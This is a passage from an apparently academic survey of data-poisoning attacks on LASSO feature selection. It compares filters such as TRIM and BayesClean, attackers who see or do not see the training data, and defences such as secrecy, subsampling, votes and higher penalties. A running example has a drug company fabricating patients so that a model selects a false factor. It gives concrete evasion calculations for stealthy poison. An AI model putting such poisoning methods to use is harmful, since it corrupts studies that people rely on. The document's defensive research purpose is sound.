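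Under the attacks in that paper, TRIM kept the test error at most 1 per cent above the clean model's for both ridge regression and the LASSO. Older methods were much less reliable. Huber regression, which limits the influence of rows with large errors, had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge model on house prices.

The paper also proves that if the attacker adds αn rows to n clean ones, the best possible trimmed model fits at least (1 − α)n of the clean rows with an average squared error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's loss. For α = 0.2, the factor is 1.25. However, TRIM may not find the best trimmed model, and it must be given the number of poisoned rows.

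The guarantee limits the error but does not restrict which features the model uses. A false feature with a coefficient of 0.0006 raises the error by far less than 25 per cent, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still include the drug company's factor.

TRIM would also have trouble finding the company's rows. In the example with 1,000 clean rows, the model's error on each of the 12 fabricated patients is 1, which is two standard deviations of the noise. About 46 real patients have larger errors. If the analyst knows that 12 rows are fake and removes the 12 with the largest errors, all 12 will be real patients. Removing them happens to make the attack harder, because rows with large errors contribute disproportionately to the strongest feature's residual correlation. Without them, that correlation falls by about 5 on average, so the attacker would need roughly 19 rows instead of 12.

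Trimming works better against an attacker who wants a large coefficient. Without a filter, adding 250 rows gives the same feature a coefficient of 0.19. TRIM would remove about 200 of those rows and reduce the coefficient to roughly 0.03, but the feature would still be in the model.

Few tests of robust regression report which features the model selects. Shin and Park report them, although their outliers are planted errors, not an optimised attack. In one test with eight relevant features, they shifted 5 per cent of the labels by a large amount. The LASSO, with λ chosen by cross-validation, kept all eight relevant features but also selected irrelevant ones in 40 per cent of the fits. Their method, which derives a sparse model from a robust regression, selected exactly those eight every time.

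The method did worse when two features were nearly identical. In another test, two measures of the valence of a material's atoms had a correlation of 0.995, and only one belonged in the true model. The method chose the wrong one in all 15 fits, with or without contamination.

### Poison that fits in

Trimming depends on poisoned rows having larger errors than clean ones, so an attacker can try to keep those errors small. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) adds this aim to the two-level problem. The attacker maximises a weighted combination of the damage to predictions and the difficulty of detecting the poison. More weight on stealth makes each poisoned row less harmful, so the attacker adds more rows to compensate.

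They found that existing filters, including TRIM, protected poorly against stealthy attacks, and that the filtered model was sometimes worse than one with no defence. Their explanation is that enough poisoned rows pull the model towards themselves. The clean rows can then have larger errors, so the filter removes them and keeps the poisoned ones.

BayesClean is a proposed filter that can be used without knowing how many rows are poisoned. It fits a Bayesian regression, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects rows whose labels are too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. Poison that conflicts with the clean data tends to increase the estimated uncertainty, which widens the range of accepted labels, so the filter discards fewer clean rows. BayesClean did better than most other filters when the attack was stealthy and a large share of the data was poisoned.

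Like the logistic regression paper, this one measures only prediction error, and its linear models use ridge regression, so it does not test whether BayesClean would keep an irrelevant feature out of a LASSO model. The drug company's rows would be hard to isolate with any filter based on prediction errors, because a cutoff strict enough to reject rows two standard deviations from the prediction would also reject about one in 22 real patients.

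## What the attacker has to know about the training data

In the worked example, 12 added rows are enough to make the model use the irrelevant feature with the strongest chance correlation, but the attacker has to know which of the 1,000 irrelevant features that is. Papers on poisoning usually assume the attacker knows this. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm's settings and the model's parameters at every step of training. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also give their attacker the training data, as a worst case, but hide the victim's filter. The drug company may know much less, since it can send fabricated patient records to another group's study without seeing the real ones.

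### Two games that differ in one step

Deng and colleagues compare a data-aware attacker, who sees the training set before choosing the poison, with a data-oblivious attacker, who knows only the distribution it comes from. Both attackers know the feature selection algorithm and may add k rows. Deng and colleagues describe each attack as a game between the attacker and a challenger, which is how cryptographers usually define security.

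| Step | Data-oblivious game | Data-aware game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker chooses k poisoned rows | The challenger draws n clean rows and shows them to the attacker |
| 2 | The challenger draws n clean rows | The attacker chooses k poisoned rows |
| 3 | The challenger selects features from the clean rows alone, then from all the rows | The same |
| 4 | The attacker wins if the two supports differ | The same |

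The absolute values in each poisoned row may add up to at most 1. The data-oblivious attacker knows the data distribution, and therefore the true coefficients, and can draw any number of practice datasets from it. The attacker lacks only the particular sample that the analyst will use.

Deng and colleagues prove that this can make an enormous difference. For any number of rows k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a sparse regression problem with normally distributed features on which the LASSO recovers the true support from clean data with high probability, and

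Pr(A wins the data-oblivious game) ≤ ε₁ for every attacker A

Pr(A wins the data-aware game) ≥ ε₂ for some attacker A

With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.99, for instance, seeing the data turns an attack that nearly always fails into one that nearly always works. The theorem guarantees that such problems exist, but a given dataset may not be one of them.

### Why seeing the data helps

The proof relies on two properties of the data distribution. The distribution is unstable if, with probability at least ε₂, a clean sample has some feature that k added rows can bring into the support. It is resilient if every fixed set of k added rows changes the support with probability at most ε₁. On an unstable distribution, a data-aware attacker looks for such a feature in the sample and adds the rows that bring it into the support. A data-oblivious attacker has to choose the rows before seeing the sample, and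 if the distribution is resilient, no fixed choice succeeds with probability greater than ε₁. Choosing the rows at random does not help, because a random choice does no better on average than the best fixed one.

A distribution can have both properties at once if three premises hold:

1. Chance brings some irrelevant feature close to selection. This is unlikely for any particular feature but likely for at least one of a great many.
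2. Which feature comes close varies from sample to sample. Deng and colleagues draw the irrelevant features independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the unstable one.
3. A poisoned row of limited size cannot push every feature at once, so the attacker has to bet on a few.

In the worked example, λ is 65 and an irrelevant feature's residual correlation has a standard deviation of 15.8. With 12 rows, a data-aware attacker needs a feature whose residual correlation is above 53 in absolute value. Each feature has a 0.08 per cent chance of this, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 qualifies is 1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. A data-oblivious attacker has to pick one feature and guess the sign of its correlation, and succeeds 0.04 per cent of the time.

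| Added rows | Data-aware attacker succeeds | Data-oblivious attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 55% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 1.3% |
| 65 | almost 100% | 50% |

The data-oblivious attacker needs 65 rows for a 50 per cent chance of success, more than five times as many as the data-aware attacker. The data-aware figures include the roughly 4 per cent of samples in which the LASSO selects an irrelevant feature without any poison.

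Most of the advantage of seeing the data comes from being free to choose the feature. Suppose only one factor would help to sell the drug company's medicine. If the company sees the data, it learns the sign of that factor's residual correlation and how many rows it needs, but it cannot switch to an easier target. With 12 rows, its chance of success rises only from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent.

The second premise can also fail. Suppose an irrelevant gene has a correlation of 0.9 with a relevant gene that the LASSO has selected with a positive coefficient. The selected gene's residual correlation is exactly λ, or 65, so the irrelevant gene's averages 0.9 of that, or 58.5, with a standard deviation of only 6.9. The irrelevant gene is close to being selected in nearly every sample, so an attacker who knows the distribution can target it without seeing any data. Adding twelve rows then gets it selected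 about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when no rows are added. Real genes are often correlated, so hiding the patients' records may protect a genetic study much less than the theorem suggests.

### The limit on row size

The third premise depends on how the rules limit a poisoned row. If the limit applies to each entry instead of to the row's total, an oblivious attacker can set every irrelevant feature to 1, every relevant feature to 0, and the label to 1. Twelve such rows raise each of the 1,000 residual correlations by 12. The attack succeeds if any of them was already above 53, which happens about 33 per cent of the time. The next table gives the best use of 12 oblivious rows that we found under each of three limits, with the relevant features set to 0.

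| Limit on the feature values in a row | Best oblivious attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values add up to at most 1 | Push one feature by 12 | 0.04% |
| Squares add up to at most 1 | Push every irrelevant feature by 0.38 | 0.2% |
| Each value is at most 1 in size | Push every irrelevant feature by 12 | 33% |

With a limit on each entry, the data-aware attacker's only advantage is knowing which way to push each feature. The oblivious attacker fails if no residual correlation is above 53, while the data-aware attacker fails only if there is also none below −53. The two conditions are equally likely and almost independent, so the data-aware attacker's chance of failure is about the square of the oblivious attacker's (0.67² = 0.45). A data-aware success rate of 99 per cent would therefore imply an oblivious rate of about 90 per cent, and the theorem would be false because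 it allows any ε₁ below ε₂.

An oblivious attacker can do better still by also using the relevant features to increase the model's error on each row, since the attacker knows the distribution and therefore their coefficients. With five relevant features whose coefficients are 0.5, each row has about three times as much effect on the model's weights for the irrelevant features, and an attack with 12 rows almost always succeeds.

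Deng and colleagues' formal definitions of unstable features and resilience limit each entry in a row, but their games and proof of resilience limit the row's total, which is the limit the theorem requires. A limit on the total is strange to enforce in practice, because a real patient has thousands of non-zero gene readings. A study that checked only whether each reading was plausible would be limiting the entries, and secrecy gives little protection under that limit.

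The proof of resilience has further gaps. It holds the labels and the selected features fixed, redraws only the unselected columns, and bounds the probability that a given poison changes the support by

2 exp(−(λ − 2k)² / 2σ₂²)

where σ₂ is the standard deviation of the residual correlations, 15.8 in our example. The argument covers only features coming in, so ruling out the removal of relevant ones takes a separate argument, such as one from large true coefficients. The bound also has no factor for the number of irrelevant features. With no poison at all (k = 0), it gives 0.04 per cent, but the true probability that the LASSO selects at least one of 1,000 irrelevant features is about 4 per cent.

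The separation holds despite this error, because the games compare the clean and poisoned supports on the same sample, so only how much the poison adds to the chance of a false selection matters. With a limit on the row's total, the attacker gains most by concentrating on one feature. Pushing one feature by 12 adds about 0.04 percentage points to that chance, whereas pushing 12 features by 1 each adds 0.007. The number of features must be large enough to make an unstable feature likely, as in the proof, but small enough that the LASSO rarely selects irrelevant features in clean samples. With 10,000 irrelevant features and λ still at 65, it would select at least one in about a third of clean samples. In our example, 1,000 features and 20 rows satisfy both conditions.

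### Experiments with part of the data

Deng and colleagues also tested attackers who see only a random part of the training set. The attacker uses the visible rows to find the feature closest to being selected, then adds single-feature rows for it. The researchers raised the visible share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 and recorded how many rows the attacker needed.

The experiment used a synthetic dataset with 300 rows and 500,000 features and averaged the results over 30 random choices of the rows visible to the attacker. The attacker who saw no rows picked a feature at random and needed far more poison than the one who saw them all. A rough estimate of the gap follows from λ, which was set to 2σ√(n log d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of features. With 500,000 features, λ is about 7.2σ√n. If the model's errors are about the size of the noise,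 the largest chance correlation among those features is about 4.8σ√n. The attacker who sees every row has to make up only the remaining 2.4σ√n, while the one who sees none has to make up the full 7.2σ√n on average, three times as much.

The results on SMK and TOX, two of the gene datasets, resembled those on the synthetic data. Even an attacker who saw half of the rows could not identify the most unstable gene, which Deng and colleagues attribute to noise. On some datasets, an attacker who saw 20 per cent of the rows did barely better than one who saw none. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a feature, the number of rows needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data. The researchers attribute this to MNIST being less noisy. If the same pixels come close to being selected in every sample, an attacker can find them from a small part of the data.

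A simple calculation suggests that partial knowledge could help the attacker more than the gene results indicate. Suppose the attacker in the worked example knows the model's coefficients but sees only a share q of the rows. The strongest residual correlation in those rows is about 53.6√q, and the hidden rows change it by an amount that averages zero. The attacker therefore needs about 65 − 53.6√q poisoned rows on average, which is 38 with a quarter of the data and 27 with half. The chosen feature is usually not the most unstable one, but it is still much better than a random choice. Attackers in the experiments also had to estimate the coefficients, probably poorly, because a fifth of SMK is only 37 patients.

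### When a substitute dataset works as well

Xiao and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in their test on malicious PDF files. They gave one attacker the training files and another a surrogate dataset, an equal number of different files from the same source. Both attackers knew the keywords and the selection algorithm. The two attacks did not differ substantially in the errors they caused or in how much they changed the list of selected keywords.

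Similar results exist for regression. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attackers who used a substitute training set to compute their poison usually caused about as much error as those who had the real one. Against the LASSO, the strongest attack caused only 3 per cent less error with the substitute set.

The two papers probably disagree mainly because their attackers have different goals. Xiao and colleagues' attacker wants to increase the classification error, and can do so by weakening or reversing the link between informative keywords and malware. That link is a property of the population, so the attacker can find it in any reasonable sample. Deng and colleagues' attacker wants to make the model use an irrelevant feature with as little poisoning as possible, and so has to exploit chance correlations, which differ from sample to sample.

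The number of features also matters, but a data-aware attacker can have a large advantage even when there are few. The PDF files had only 114 features, whereas SMK has 19,993. With 100 irrelevant features in the worked example, a data-aware attacker would need only 23 rows, compared with the oblivious attacker's 65. A malware writer who wanted any one useless keyword on the list might therefore gain a good deal from seeing the real training files, though Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

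### Separation for prediction error

Deng and colleagues prove a second separation for an attacker who does want to cause errors. The examples are random points in a plane, and a straight line through the origin separates the two classes. The learner picks the line that misclassifies the fewest training points, and the attacker may add a share ε of poisoned points. A data-aware attacker can cause an error of order ε, while an oblivious attacker can cause an average error of at most order ε². Ignoring constant factors, with 10 per cent poison this is the difference between 10 per cent and 1 per cent error.

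The data-aware attacker first finds the line the learner would fit to the clean data, then picks a rotated version that misclassifies slightly fewer clean points than there are poisoned points. The attacker places all the poison on the original line, with labels that contradict that line, so the rotated line fits better. An oblivious attacker does not know where the line is, so on average only a share of order ε of the poison falls in the narrow wedge around the line where poison matters. This produces the second factor of ε.

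In this result, the true line is random and the attacker has to choose the poison before learning it, whereas the oblivious attacker in the game for feature selection knows the distribution, including the true coefficients. Somebody with a surrogate dataset could estimate the line and place the poison close to it. In the accompanying experiment, with 1,000 training points and up to 20 per cent poison, the formula for the "data-aware" poison depends only on the true line and ε, not on the training points. That attack's damage rose linearly with ε, while three oblivious strategies based on random points had no consistent effect. The result is therefore compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that surrogate data are enough to cause errors.

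Deng and colleagues find a wider gap between attackers who see the data and those who don't when the attack consists of deleting examples. A data-aware attacker can delete every point between the true line and a slightly rotated one, so the learner cannot tell the two lines apart. Deleting points without seeing them leaves a smaller random sample, and the learner's error still goes to zero as the dataset grows.

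### Keeping the training data secret

If attackers do better when they see the training data, an analyst might defend a study by hiding the data. Deng and colleagues suggest secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let several organisations train a model together without seeing one another's records. A dishonest participant would then know only its own records and perhaps the general distribution of the data. They hope this defence will give organisations a selfish reason to protect privacy.

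Security specialists distrust defences that depend on secrecy. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the attacker's ignorance of a defence should only be an additional protection. Deng and colleagues reply that their proposal is different, because the attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution, and only the random draw of the sample stays hidden, like a cryptographic key. The distinction is fair in principle, but a key is easy to replace and nobody else needs to read it, whereas many people handle patients' records. Anyone can download the SMK and TOX datasets.

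Even perfect secrecy gives limited protection. In the worked example, it raises the number of poisoned rows needed for an even chance of success from 12 to 65, or from 1.2 to 6.5 per cent of the clean data. This would stop the drug company if it could fabricate only 20 patients, but not if it ran one of the hospitals in the study. An attacker who can query the trained model may also learn about the hidden data. *Truth Serum* (2022) shows that poisoning a model can make it reveal more about other people's training examples, so an attacker could use an early round of poison to prepare a later one. Training with differential privacy counters this by limiting how much any one record can affect the model, and its guarantees hold even against an attacker who sees the whole dataset.

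An analyst can also limit what the attacker knows without hiding the data. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) propose collecting a much larger sample than the algorithm needs and running the algorithm on a random part of it. The attacker may see every row but cannot predict which ones the analyst will use. They prove that this makes a data-aware attacker about as weak as an oblivious one when the attack adds rows, and they point out that it would protect the LASSO in the setting of Deng and colleagues' theorem.

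Suppose the analyst in the worked example has 100,000 clean rows, the attacker adds 1,200, the same share as before, and the analyst fits the LASSO to a random 1,000 rows. The strongest chance correlation in the full dataset is about 536, but the sample retains only about 5 of it and has new chance correlations of its own. The sample contains about 12 poisoned rows, and the attacker succeeds roughly 0.2 per cent of the time. If the analyst instead used all the rows, with λ raised to 650, the attacker would need only about 114 poisoned rows. However, sampling reduces statistical power. With 1,000 rows, the LASSO misses relevant features with coefficients below about 0.07, while with 100,000 it could find coefficients a tenth of that size.

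Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extend the guarantee to all the usual kinds of corruption, including deleted and altered rows. They conclude that private data are not much more robust than public data. This is consistent with the result of Deng and colleagues, who fix both the algorithm and the number of rows, because Blanc and Valiant let the analyst change both. Their theorem requires a sample of order n⁴(ln D)²/δ⁴ to run an algorithm on n rows, where D is the number of values an attacker could change a row into and δ is the permitted difference between the two attackers' success rates.

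Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite the problem of testing the mean of a normal distribution, which takes n samples against an oblivious attacker who adds rows but at least about n^(4/3) against a data-aware one. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a case in which a learner can estimate an unknown distribution despite oblivious additions, but no finite sample is enough against data-aware ones. Their example, which they call somewhat contrived, needs data with infinitely many possible values, so the guarantee based on D does not apply.

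Genetic studies cannot recruit the n⁴ patients that the proof requires. With n = 187, as in SMK, that is about 1.2 billion patients, before the other factors in the requirement are included. The calculation with 100,000 rows suggests that the real requirement may be far lower, but a study with only 187 patients cannot spare any for subsampling. Hiding the records is then one of the few ways to keep the attacker from finding the unstable gene.

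## What the attacks mean for feature selection in sparse models

An analyst who cannot hide the training data can still choose how to select features. The attacks on the LASSO suggest that methods that drop most features may be unusually easy to mislead. If so, the analyst should prefer a method that keeps them all.

### Whether sparsity is the weakness

The LASSO reduces variance, which is how much a model's predictions change from one training set to the next, but adds some bias, or systematic error. Xiao and colleagues argue that lower variance protects a model against random disturbances but not against poisoning, because poisoned rows push the model in one direction and so add to the bias. They point out that evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model, also work better against sparse models. In their test on malicious PDF files, ridge regression withstood poisoning better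 than the LASSO. However, they did not measure bias and variance separately, and they suggest doing so in future work.

The LASSO does resist one kind of disturbance. Xu, Mannor and Caramanis (2008) show that it solves a regression problem in which an opponent may shift each feature's column by a vector of length at most c. Let r be the vector of the model's errors and ‖r‖ its length. Shifting column j changes the errors by a vector of length at most c|θⱼ|, so the opponent can increase their total length to at most

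‖r‖ + c Σⱼ |θⱼ|

and achieves this by lining up every shift with r. Minimising this worst case gives the LASSO's solution with λ = c‖r‖. In the worked example with 1,000 clean rows, ‖r‖ is 15.8 and λ is 65, so c is 4.1, or about 13 per cent of the length of a column.

This limits the size of the LASSO's errors but does not protect the support, because the same disturbances can add any irrelevant feature to the model. If the opponent shifts an irrelevant feature's column by 4.1 in the direction of r, the feature's residual correlation rises by 4.1 × 15.8 = 65, which is enough to bring it into the model if that correlation was already positive. Otherwise, an equal shift in the opposite direction is enough.

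Ridge regression's advantage is also smaller than it looks. It gives nearly every irrelevant feature a non-zero weight before any attack, so it doesn't meaningfully select features. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 or 50 keywords with the largest weights, so their result shows only that ridge regression's ranking was stable. The comparison may also have been unfair to the LASSO. If the LASSO gave fewer than 30 keywords a non-zero weight, arbitrarily chosen keywords with zero weight filled the rest of its list.

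In a version of the worked example with five relevant and 100 irrelevant features, all uncorrelated in the sample, the number of rows an attacker must add depends heavily on the cutoff for selecting features. Because the features are uncorrelated, ridge regression ranks the irrelevant ones by the same sums that the LASSO compares with λ. An analyst who keeps the top ten features gets five irrelevant ones even without an attack, and the weakest of these has a sum of about 31. A typical irrelevant feature has a sum of 10.7, so an attacker must add about 21 rows to move it into the top ten, compared with 55 to make the LASSO select it at λ = 65. If the analyst instead kept only the features whose ridge coefficients correspond to sums above 65, the two methods would select the same features.

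Bias is no reason to prefer ridge regression here either. Twelve poisoned rows aimed at a typical irrelevant feature move its ridge coefficient by about 0.01. Its LASSO coefficient stays at exactly zero, because the residual correlation reaches only 22.7.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) also makes a theoretical case against sparsity by proving that a sparse algorithm cannot be uniformly stable. An algorithm is uniformly stable if changing one row of any dataset changes its error on any example by at most a small amount that shrinks as the dataset grows. The paper calls this result a no-free-lunch theorem because an analyst has to give up some of one property to get the other. The LASSO is therefore not stable, whereas ridge regression is known to be.

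Duplicate features show how a single row can change which feature the LASSO selects. Suppose features A and B are identical in all 1,000 rows and have a combined effect of 0.5. With λ = 65, the LASSO's penalty is the same however it divides the weight between them. If we add one row in which A is 1, B is 0 and the label is 1, A gets a coefficient of 0.44 and B gets zero. If B is 1 and A is 0 in that row instead, B gets all the weight. Switching the row therefore changes the prediction for a case with A = 1 and B = 0 by 0.44, and a larger dataset would not reduce the effect. Ridge regression with a penalty of 65 gives each feature about 0.24, and switching the row moves each coefficient by about 0.01.

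Setting coefficients to zero does not by itself cause this conflict, because the elastic net sets small coefficients to zero and is still uniformly stable. Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, prove that penalties which are strongly convex on bounded domains give uniform stability, and the elastic net's penalty is strongly convex because it includes the squared coefficients. Unlike the LASSO, the elastic net divides the weight equally between duplicate features, so the instability must come from dropping one of two features that are identical in the data.

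But uniform stability does not stop a feature-adding attack. Like the LASSO, the elastic net selects a feature when the absolute value of the feature's correlation with the residual exceeds λ. When features are uncorrelated, the 12 rows that add the strongest irrelevant feature to the LASSO model also add it to the elastic net model. The list of selected features changes even though, as the theorem requires, the predictions barely do. This fits the PDF experiment, in which the elastic net's feature list deteriorated almost as fast as the LASSO's.

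The theorem is also about the worst possible dataset. Smith and Thakurta note that it does not apply to their LASSO guarantee because they make stronger assumptions about the data.

### When added rows cannot change the support

Smith and Thakurta prove that adding or removing k rows leaves the LASSO's support unchanged if the dataset meets the following conditions, where n is the number of clean rows, p the number of features, s the number of relevant features and σ the standard deviation of the noise.

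1. **Limited values.** Every feature value is between −1 and 1, and every label between −s and s. The same limits apply to the attacker's rows.
2. **Clear effects.** The size of every non-zero true coefficient is between Φ and 1 − Φ, where Φ is a number that the theorem specifies. Weaker effects could drop out of the model.
3. **Incoherence.** The relevant features do not predict any irrelevant one well. To check this, the analyst regresses an irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, reverses the sign of each coefficient that belongs to a feature with a negative effect, and adds up the results. The total must be less than 1/4 in size. An irrelevant gene with a correlation of 0.9 with one relevant gene would fail.
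4. **Distinct relevant features.** No combination of the relevant columns nearly cancels out. Formally, if X is the table of relevant features, the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is at least Ψn. Any combination whose squared weights add up to 1 then has a sum of squares of at least Ψn.
5. **Bounded noise.** After removing the part of the noise that the relevant features can fit, its residual correlation with every irrelevant feature is at most 2σ√(n log p).

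The analyst sets λ to 4σ√(n log p), twice the limit in condition 5. The support is then safe from k rows if

s² ≤ σ√(n log p) / (2k(1/Ψ + 1))

and Φ is the larger of (16σ/Ψ)√(s log p / n) and 8ks^(3/2)/(Ψn).

Consider a dataset with 10,000 rows, 1,000 features of which five are relevant, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, where each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, which respects the limits. The best possible value of Ψ is 1, because the eigenvalues of XᵀX average at most n. The inequality then allows k to be at most 2.6, or two whole rows. But the theorem does not cover this case, because Φ is 0.94 and condition 2 would require coefficients that are both above 0.94 and below 0.06. With these values of s, p and σ, the theorem needs more than 35,000 rows.

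The table compares the inequality with the single-feature attack, which needs λ minus the strongest chance correlation. The last row uses labels of 5 or −5, which Smith and Thakurta's limits allow.

| | 10,000 clean rows | 100,000 clean rows |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1,051 | 3,325 |
| Added rows allowed by the inequality | 2 | 8 |
| True coefficients covered | none | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Rows the attack needs, labels of ±1 | about 710 | about 2,250 |
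| Rows the attack needs, labels of ±5 | about 140 | about 450 |

The proof overestimates how much one added row can do. With five relevant features, it allows for each added row changing a residual correlation by up to 100 through shifts in the selected coefficients and by up to 22 directly. The figure of 100 is based on an irrelevant column being almost perfectly correlated with the relevant ones, which condition 3 already rules out. In this example, the columns are nearly uncorrelated, so the true figure is close to zero.

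The proof also contains an arithmetic slip. It bounds residual correlations on the clean data by half of λ, but conditions 3 and 5 together bound them only by three quarters of λ. In the example with 100,000 rows, the largest residual correlation is about a third of λ, so the slip does not change the figure of eight rows.

Deng and colleagues say their attack shows that the theorem is tight. It is tight in n and p, since the guaranteed number of rows and the number the attack needs both grow in proportion to √(n log p), but not in the constants or in s. Doubling the number of relevant features divides the guaranteed number of rows by four, but the single-feature attack with labels of ±1 needs as many rows as before. The argument also assumes that the data are normally distributed and that there are enough features for one to come close to selection by chance. When Deng and colleagues restate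 the theorem, they omit the factor n from condition 4. Without that factor, a bound of 1 would be trivial to satisfy, since the smallest eigenvalue in the example with 100,000 rows is close to 100,000.

Even modest correlations can prevent the theorem from applying to a dataset. If two of the five relevant features have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible Ψ falls to 0.5 and Φ doubles to 0.59, so even 100,000 rows are too few for the theorem to apply. For the SMK lung cancer data, the theorem could protect against at most one added row, and only if a single gene were relevant and the noise had a standard deviation below 0.14, with labels ranging from −1 to 1.

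Smith and Thakurta also analyse a version of the LASSO with a Huber loss, which changes from squared to linear once the error exceeds 5√(s log n). For large s, this version needs fewer rows for the same guarantee, because the term s⁴k²/log p in the required sample size becomes s³k² log n/log p. With five relevant features and 100,000 rows, however, the loss becomes linear only above an error of 38, and the limits on values keep every error below 10. With that many rows, the change would have no effect until there were about 72 relevant features.

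### Measuring how fragile a selection is

Instead of relying on a general theorem, an analyst can ask how close a particular dataset is to a different result. Smith and Thakurta define its distance to instability as the number of rows that somebody would have to add or remove to reach a dataset whose support one further row could change. Calculating this exactly would generally mean searching all nearby datasets, so they derive a lower bound from four quantities that are easy to compute:

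- the largest residual correlation among the unselected features
- the smallest eigenvalue for the selected features
- the smallest selected coefficient
- the largest selected coefficient

Each of the four quantities has a safe threshold and a maximum amount by which one row can change it. Dividing each quantity's distance from its threshold by that maximum gives a number of rows, and the smallest of the four numbers determines the bound.

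In the example with 100,000 rows, this test certifies that two added rows cannot change the support. The residual correlations prevent it from certifying a larger number. The test also requires the user to supply values such as s and Ψ. *Better Private Linear Regression Through Better Private Feature Selection*, a 2023 paper, calls the need for such detailed knowledge of the best LASSO model a significant practical obstacle.

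An upper bound on the distance is much easier to get, because the single-feature attack gives an amount of poison that is enough to change the list. In the original worked example, this bound is 12 rows, calculated from λ − |αⱼ| for the strongest irrelevant feature.

The same calculation can test features the model has already selected. The analyst leaves one out, refits the model and checks how far that feature's residual correlation exceeds λ. For a relevant feature with a coefficient of 0.5, the margin is 435. After the drug company adds its 12 fabricated patients, its factor has a residual correlation of 65.6, which exceeds λ by only 0.6. Deleting any one of the fabricated patients, or any one of about 80 real patients, would remove the factor from the model. The analyst would learn that the finding depends on single patients, though not which patients are fake.

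Genuine but weak features can look just as fragile, and the company can increase its factor's margin by fabricating more patients. Thirty fabricated patients would give the factor a margin of about 19, but matching the relevant feature's margin of 435 would take about 447. Publishing the margins with the list would therefore mean that a convincing attack needs far more fabricated patients.

Significance tests offer limited protection. An ordinary test ignores that the analyst picked the feature because it fitted this dataset well. Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, add randomness to the selection so that it depends less on any particular sample, then use that stability to correct the confidence intervals. This corrects for the false evidence that comes from chance, which is most of the false evidence in the worked example. But an attacker can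 pass a stricter test by adding more rows. A simple correction for testing about 1,000 features requires a coefficient about 4.1 standard errors from zero, which is roughly where the 12 patients put the company's factor. A few more patients would put it clearly above that threshold.

### What a higher penalty costs

The simplest defence is to raise λ, which forces the attacker to add more rows but also makes the LASSO miss weaker effects. The table shows this trade-off for the worked example. The third column gives how large a coefficient must be for the LASSO to select it about 98 per cent of the time. The last column gives the squared error added by shrinking the five relevant coefficients, compared with a noise variance of 0.25.

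| λ | Rows to add the strongest irrelevant feature | Coefficient reliably selected | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 47 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 165 | 112 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 247 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Raising the penalty from 65 to 100 seems worthwhile if the analyst expects effects of 0.2 or more, since the attacker then needs about four times as many rows. Refitting the selected features by least squares removes the extra error. For a disease influenced by many genes with small effects, the same change could discard most of the genes the study was meant to find.

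Smith and Thakurta's guarantee requires even larger effects. Their Φ is usually 4√s/Ψ times λ/n, so with five relevant features and Ψ = 1, the theorem covers only coefficients of at least about nine times λ/n. The smallest coefficient guaranteed to stay in the model therefore grows in proportion to λ.

Analysts often choose λ by prediction error on held-out data, which favors smaller values. In the worked example, shrinkage at large values of λ increases prediction error, while irrelevant features with tiny coefficients do little harm to predictions. Prediction error is lowest at a λ of about 35, where the LASSO selects about 27 irrelevant features with no attack at all, and the drug company could add a typical factor with 25 rows instead of 55. An analyst who wants a trustworthy list of features should therefore choose λ for that list separately from λ for the prediction model.

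### Robust sums

Robust sparse regression is meant to reduce the influence of suspicious rows without raising the threshold for every feature. *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) proposes replacing the sums of products the LASSO uses with trimmed sums, which leave out the largest products. A row with a feature value and label of 100 contributes 10,000 to an ordinary sum but nothing to a trimmed one.

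Trimming, like the filters that drop badly fitting rows, does little against the drug company's 12 patients. This is because each of them contributes exactly 1 to the sum for the company's factor, while about 62 of the 1,000 real patients have contributions larger than 1 in absolute value.

Robust methods therefore remove the need to trust that every value is within a reasonable range. This forces an attacker to use many ordinary-looking rows instead of one extreme row, but it doesn't address the company's attack, which used 12 ordinary rows. A method that ignored those rows would also have to ignore 12 honest patients with the same readings, and so lose some of the evidence for weak but real effects.

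### Voting over random subsamples

A vote can achieve much more if the analyst has plenty of data. Smith and Thakurta draw many random subsamples, including each row with a small probability q, run the LASSO on each one, and return the support that comes up most often. A poisoned row can influence only the subsamples that contain it, so a few rows cannot change the outcome of a clear vote.

Their proof considers the case where no row appears in more than 2mq of the m subsamples, twice the expected number. Adding or removing a row then changes the count for any support by at most 2mq, and the winner's lead over the runner-up by at most 4mq. Dividing the lead by 4mq therefore gives a lower bound on the distance to instability. Unlike the test based on eigenvalues and coefficients, this bound works for any selection method and needs no assumptions about the features.

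Suppose the analyst has 100,000 rows like those in the worked example and sets q to 0.01, so each subsample has about 1,000 rows. With λ = 65, about 96 per cent of clean subsamples select exactly the five relevant features. No other support gets more than a tiny share, so the lead is about 0.96m and the vote withstands at least 0.96/0.04 = 24 rows.

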